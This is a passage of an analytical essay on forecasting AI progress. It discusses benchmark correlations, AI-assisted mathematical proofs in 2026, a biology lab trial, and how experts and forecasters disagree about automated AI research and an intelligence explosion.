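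The choice of benchmarks probably strengthens the common factor too. Most benchmarks ask for answers that a program can score, so a model that learns to work through such questions and answer them clearly will improve on many of them at once. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks on the same subject and 0.68 between benchmarks on different ones. The small gap suggests that the subject matters less than one might expect. But some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and Epoch AI warns that wide ranges of release dates inflate the correlations, since a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at nearly everything.

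The common factor is still useful for prediction. Ruan and colleagues predicted how well GPT-4 would do as an agent from its scores on simpler tests, using a formula they had fitted to weaker models. Such predictions work as long as developers keep training models broadly. If a research loop selected models only for skill at AI design, the correlations found in broadly trained models might not hold.

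### Mathematics and the laboratory in 2026

Mathematics shows how quickly AI can advance in one field. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress related to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie where the hypothesis puts them, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that in September an internal OpenAI model settled another famous problem by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. OpenAI released 377 more results on 6 October.

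On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs that AlphaProof also used. By the next day, independent mathematicians had confirmed every step with several proof-checking programs, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026).

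These results needed very different amounts of human help. Most of the October results came from a single prompt, but Alpöge guided Claude for months on the Riemann proof (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). According to *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's running column on AI and mathematics, that proof seems to have required its human guide's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. So even in the field that suits AI best, a human and an AI produced the year's hardest result together.

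Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks, even though leading models were already beating experts on written tests of planning and troubleshooting laboratory procedures.

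The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, and a trial of this size could miss a moderate benefit. It also measured what novices achieved with the models' advice, which depends on whether they asked the right questions and could put the answers into practice. A skilled technician might have achieved more with the same models. But the trial shows that a high score on questions about laboratory work is a poor predictor of practical results.

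For business, the best evidence is about individual tasks, not running a company. Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks are meant to represent paid work. One covers professional tasks, another covers work at a computer's command line, and two test agents that use tools while talking to a customer or other user. These four did not form a separate factor. A model's average on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in its scores on these four, and adding more factors raised this only to 81%.

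When Zhu predicted one of these benchmarks, the average still included the other three, so the result is weaker evidence of broad ability than it looks. All four also give a model a defined task and a score at the end, whereas an owner has to decide which tasks are worth doing and may wait a year to learn whether the decision was right.

### What the slower fields lack

A missing measure of success can't be the whole explanation. Anyone can see whether a cell culture has grown, a robot has folded a shirt or a shop has made a profit. These results are about as clear as a valid proof, but they arrive slowly and each one costs money. A robot making one attempt every minute, day and night, would need 84 years to match the number of chess games AlphaZero played against itself. Simulation is much faster, but a robot trained that way also learns the simulator's mistakes.

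Business decisions are also hard to learn from because nobody can repeat a year with a different price to see what would have happened. The profit or loss that follows a decision may not show whether it was a good one, so an AI system would need many similar companies, or a very long time, to learn to tell good decisions from bad.

Data is scarce in these fields for different reasons. Companies keep their accounts and discussions private. Biologists publish their procedures, but may never write down much of what makes a procedure work, such as how hard to shake a tube. The laboratory trial suggests that these missing details matter even when physical access is not a problem, because the novices could handle the equipment themselves and still did no better with AI advice. Attaching a robot to the same model would not supply those details.

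A program could check the Riemann proof only because people had spent years building Lean and Mathlib, a library of mathematics written in Lean. Mathlib already contained a formal statement of the hypothesis. Other fields could build similar infrastructure, such as an automated laboratory that runs the same procedure hundreds of times and records every movement. Building it would take much longer than training a model, and the experiments would still take days.

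### Which parts of AI research resemble mathematics

An agent can do AI research entirely through a computer, by starting experiments, reading the results and changing the code, so the main physical limit is the supply of chips. Companies also have years of their own code, experiment logs and internal discussions, which they could use as training data. In both respects AI research is closer to mathematics than to biology. Parts of AI research differ mainly in how long it takes to check a result and how far anyone can trust the check.

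| Work | What counts as success | Rough time for one check |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a low-level routine | The same output in less time | Seconds to minutes |
| Improving how a small model trains | Lower error from the same compute | Minutes to days |
| Finding out whether a method works at full size | A better model after a large training run | Three months or more |
| Choosing a research direction | No agreed score | Months to years |

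The first two kinds of work resemble mathematics, and AlphaEvolve and Karpathy's autoresearch program have already made progress on them. The third resembles laboratory biology, where results are clear but slow and expensive to get. Running one after another, a lab could fit about 105,000 five-minute tests into a year, but only four three-month training runs. The fourth is more like running a business. A company's records include results only for the ideas it tried, so a model trained on them would learn judgement from a biased sample. The poor results on TASTE, where models had to pick the better of two research proposals, are consistent with this.

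One of the checks on the Riemann proof is much harder to apply to AI research. Torres lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posed shortly before. Does the theorem as written in Lean mean what mathematicians mean by it? Does the code run without errors, does it really prove that theorem, and does it do so without exploiting a fault in the checking program? AI researchers can answer close equivalents of the last three by running code and guarding the test against tampering. The first is much harder for them because, while mathematicians agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, no benchmark score fully captures what people mean by a better model.

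AI researchers also sometimes need an explanation of why a method works. People could accept that the Riemann hypothesis is true without understanding the proof, and a company can use a faster routine without knowing why it is faster. But a researcher who finds that a method works on small models has to know why before predicting whether it will work on a model a thousand times larger. If the only evidence is a long record of changes that each raised a score, the researcher can only guess until the large run finishes.

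AI reviewers may extend checking to work that no proof-checker can handle. The day after Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician posted a colleague's 940-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written by a person in ordinary mathematical language. Within hours, according to Torres, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. Flaws in a research plan are harder to establish, because there are no agreed rules for judging research plans as there are for proofs.

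## What forecasters and researchers expect, and why they differ

Nobody can yet measure what happens once AI does nearly all AI research, so the evidence is mostly people's judgement, which depends heavily on the question they are asked. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for human-level AI under one definition and 2116 under another.

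### Interviews, a workshop and a survey

In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine a fully automated company. In the scenario, described in Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), 30 AI copies replace each employee and think 30 times as fast. That gives the company 900 times as much research labour, while its compute keeps growing at the usual rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast.

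Most of the researchers said the main limit is how long experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for chips. Extra labour could still get more out of each chip by catching subtle bugs, stopping bad runs early and running more small tests, which are often limited by the time it takes to code them. But small tests can miss methods that work only in large models. Training on human feedback, for example, may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works for GPT-3. The researchers disagreed about the value of choosing experiments better. One thought people already choose well and that noise in the results limits any improvement, while another thought a few experiments are worth far more than the rest.

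Greenblatt's formula gives a figure near the top of their range. With 900 times the labour, software progress would be about 42 times as fast (900^0.55). If chips supply half of overall progress and keep improving at their old pace, the overall speed-up is about 21. An answer of 2 implies that software improves three times as fast, which requires an exponent on labour of about 0.16 instead of 0.55. Forethought found the five through its own contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress, so the range may leave out more sceptical views.

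In January 2026, Toner and colleagues reported on a July 2025 workshop of people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Most participants with strong views expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. They broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but disagreed about how likely it was.

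Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle this, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. When models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, someone expecting slow progress could call it a sign of limited intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools. When AI automates more research tasks, the person expecting slow progress can reply that these were the easy ones to specify and check. Setting research directions will probably be among the last tasks AI automates, so clear data on it may not arrive until shortly before full automation. As a partial remedy, Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from engineering to running experiments, and then to proposing them.

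METR (2025) tried to find out which results would change people's minds. It worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records at predicting other events. Both groups estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

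When both groups assumed that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, their medians became 20.5% and 18%. METR concludes that results on such projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. But the experts hardly changed their forecasts, so almost all the convergence came from the superforecasters, and in groups this small the medians could be close by chance. Assuming that AI had beaten people at day-long research tasks made little difference, since many participants already expected that by 2027.

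### From automated coding to general ability

The AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts on a model with three stages.

1. **Automating coding.** This stage ends when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The original version of the model estimates the date by extending METR's time horizons, with adjustments for changes in the growth of compute and for the help AI gives to research.
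2. **Automating research judgement.** AI gets better at choosing and interpreting experiments until it matches the best human researcher. The group calls such a system a superhuman AI researcher, and a company that has one no longer needs human researchers.
3. **Self-improvement without people.** AI goes on to match or beat top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and may then go far beyond them.

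Better coding adds less and less in the third stage, because the company runs short of compute for experiments. Most further acceleration has to come from better judgement about which experiments to run. In the December 2025 version, if only that judgement improved, each doubling of AI's research speed-up took 20% longer than the one before in the median case, but successive doublings took less time in 38% of simulations.

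If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take about 22 months when each takes 20% longer than the last, but only about eight when each takes 30% less time, as the group's earlier model assumed. The difference depends largely on how fast AI's research judgement improves. The group estimated this from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on other measures, which is a weak basis if judgement improves more slowly than skills that are easier to test, as the poor results on TASTE suggest.

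In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a simpler way to estimate the end of the first stage. Daniel Kokotajlo thought AI was making engineers at AI companies twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months. He expected full automation of coding at a speed-up of about 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

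5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

and gives a date of May 2028. Starting from a speed-up of 1.2, the higher result in METR's second trial, moves the date to May 2029. Starting from 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring, moves it to September 2027. The uncertainty about today's speed-up therefore shifts the forecast by more than a year and a half, even if everyone agrees on the trend.

### The forecasts of November 2026

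The group's median dates for fully automated coding had been getting earlier all year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the first change mainly to faster-than-expected progress by coding agents.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | About 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Earlier by a similar amount |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

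On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecasts much more in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher, the later milestone, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

METR's assessment of Anthropic was the largest single reason. Lifland and colleagues calculate from it that AI progress is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, which was the most aggressive.

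They then estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. Extending the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending staff's own estimates of their speed-up gave mid-2028. The full model gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure. The results look consistent, but nearly all depend on evidence from Anthropic, and METR would not have been surprised if the company's overall speed-up were only 1.3. If AI caused 80% of that increase, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.2, and the August forecasts would need much less correction.

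Other people revised their views the same month. Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He explained why he changed his mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his forecast in an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that shorter forecasts were right but worried that some people were overreacting. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

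| Who | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years; as good as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Christiano | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if companies do not slow down |
| Mowshowitz | Somewhat under 50% for a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert |
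| Erdil | About 20% for the same event; a median of 2040 for full automation |

These forecasts cover different events and periods. If Christiano's one-in-three chance stayed the same for a second year, the chance over two years would be about 56%, close to Kokotajlo's figure and well above Erdil's.

Erdil says his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is about whether software can keep improving itself when chips and real-world data stay roughly fixed. An explosion would require this self-improvement loop to continue through many orders of magnitude of improvement. Erdil doesn't rule this out but thinks the evidence is too weak to make it likely. His view is consistent with the economic estimates, which leave open both how strong the loop is and how much it depends on experiment compute. Kokotajlo is more confident, partly because he thinks full automation of AI research is very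 close, though he accepts some uncertainty about how much progress would accelerate afterwards.

Christiano's main short-term worry also starts with the automation of AI development, which he expects to rapidly increase both the amount and the quality of research labour (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

### Whether AI research can advance without much judgement

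Patel argues that AI research may need less judgement than people think, and his main example is mathematics. Models that could barely do high-school competition problems in 2024 had solved a Millennium Prize problem by autumn 2026. Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence the models can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that they solved the problem without those abilities.

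Patel thinks skill at solving well-defined problems is even more useful in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians mainly want to understand ideas, so settling many obscure conjectures is of limited use to them. An AI company mainly wants to know whether a change improves a model, and can use the change without knowing why it works. Patel also reports AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier than they did. If useful combinations of existing ideas often go unnoticed that long, persistent AI agents with very wide knowledge could find many of them.

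There is good reason to expect many small improvements to speed up progress. But small experiments can give misleading results, so someone would still have to decide which promising combinations deserve a full-size run.

*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses a related objection from Cindy Wu, a reader, who argued that most of the work lies in turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them. Patel replies that good measures already exist or are easy to think of. Companies can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity.

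Those measures are harder to game than an ordinary benchmark, but they don't cover everything. Passing the relativity test would be impressive, but the test gives almost no guidance to a researcher whose models all fail it. Wu's objection is weakest for predicting text, where the measure is already used daily, and strongest for long, messy work.

### How soon other fields would follow

In its November forecasts, the AI Futures Project expects that automated AI research will probably arrive during 2027, and it gives a 35% to 65% chance that general ability will arrive before 2028. The group must therefore think that a few months could be enough to get from one to the other. Yet this step is one of the least developed parts of its model. In its December 2025 description, the group calls the conversion from AI research ability to general ability "very rough".

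Kokotajlo expects today's weaknesses, such as needing a great deal of data to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates. He thinks the resulting AI could then learn from all sorts of experience. Christiano argues that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have very little chance of competing with it. Both expect AI researchers to build a better general learner.

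Patel gives more evidence for this route. Google researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also worked for predicting text and generating images. Developers first used reasoning models for school mathematics and simple programming, and the same approach then helped in many other fields. He accepts that GPT-6 is still narrow by human standards, since it can't do his video editor's job. But it is much better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and he expects automated research to produce as much progress in a single year as there was between the two models.

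GPT-3 came out in 2020, so that means about six years of progress in one year. Much of the original improvement came from using more chips. If chips and software contributed equally, and the use of chips keeps growing at its old pace, software would have to improve 11 times as fast as before. If experiment compute also stays on its old trend, researchers would have to be about 78 times as productive by Greenblatt's formula, without accounting for ideas getting harder to find. The 900-fold increase in the Forethought scenario would be more than enough, but the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in October would be too small.

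Progress over the past six years also required a lot of new data. Patel and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from better filtering and model-generated text. Patel points out that machine learning researchers can do this work without expertise in other fields, so automated researchers could do it too.

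Gains from better filtering weaken the argument that every improvement needs new experts and new data, but filtering can't recover facts that nobody wrote down. One researcher in the Forethought interviews gave robotics, protein folding and fusion reactor control as examples where progress needs real-world data, and suggested using the extra AI labour to build laboratories that give results faster.

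METR's 2025 survey suggests that people can agree about AI research and still disagree about its effects. Participants also estimated the chance of four extreme events, including COVID-scale disasters and world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median estimate was over 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed AI progress had sped up threefold or even tenfold, but the gap remained.

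In their explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could do almost anything a person can. The superforecasters were split on that, and many expected physical and technical barriers, or human intervention, to prevent the extreme events. Evidence that AI research is accelerating would therefore do little to settle how quickly the effects of that acceleration will reach the rest of the world.

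### How earlier forecasts turned out

Recent forecasts have both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had earlier thought very fast progress that year was plausible, perhaps enough to bring METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by then. Progress had instead been only about 50% faster than the historical rate. But his prediction of only a small speed-up in 2026 now looks too low.

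In December 2025, just before a year of rapid progress, the AI Futures Project changed its model and pushed back its forecast for full automation of coding by three to five years. About two years of the change came from expecting less help from AI before that point. The old model had left out the growing difficulty of finding software improvements and the compute needed for experiments. Correcting these errors was reasonable, but if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the corrected model underestimated how soon AI would speed up research.

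The group's assessments of its *AI 2027* scenario also changed quickly. According to the blog Second Thoughts, the group put AI's help with research at only 17% of the predicted level in an early review. In August 2026 it judged that events overall were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. By November, it estimated that AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario. This swing probably reflects poor measurements as well as real change.

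Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many forecasts with actual progress in the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. These results are a reason to take short forecasts more seriously, but they cover only 18 months of unusually fast progress, which favours anyone who usually predicts fast progress.

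Anthropic has made a forecast that can be tested soon, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt judged this unlikely. He gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished it had been more precise and included earlier milestones that people could check.

Some of the largest underestimates concern work that is easy to check. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt says he had expected time horizons on such programming tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's suite. He now puts the difference at about 20 times, and thinks it could be well over 100. He estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are a half to a third as long as on METR's suite. These estimates imply that horizons on easily checked tasks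 are some 40 to 60 times as long as on ordinary company work. Someone who greatly underestimated AI on easily checked tasks therefore has little reason to raise their forecasts for ordinary company work by the same amount.
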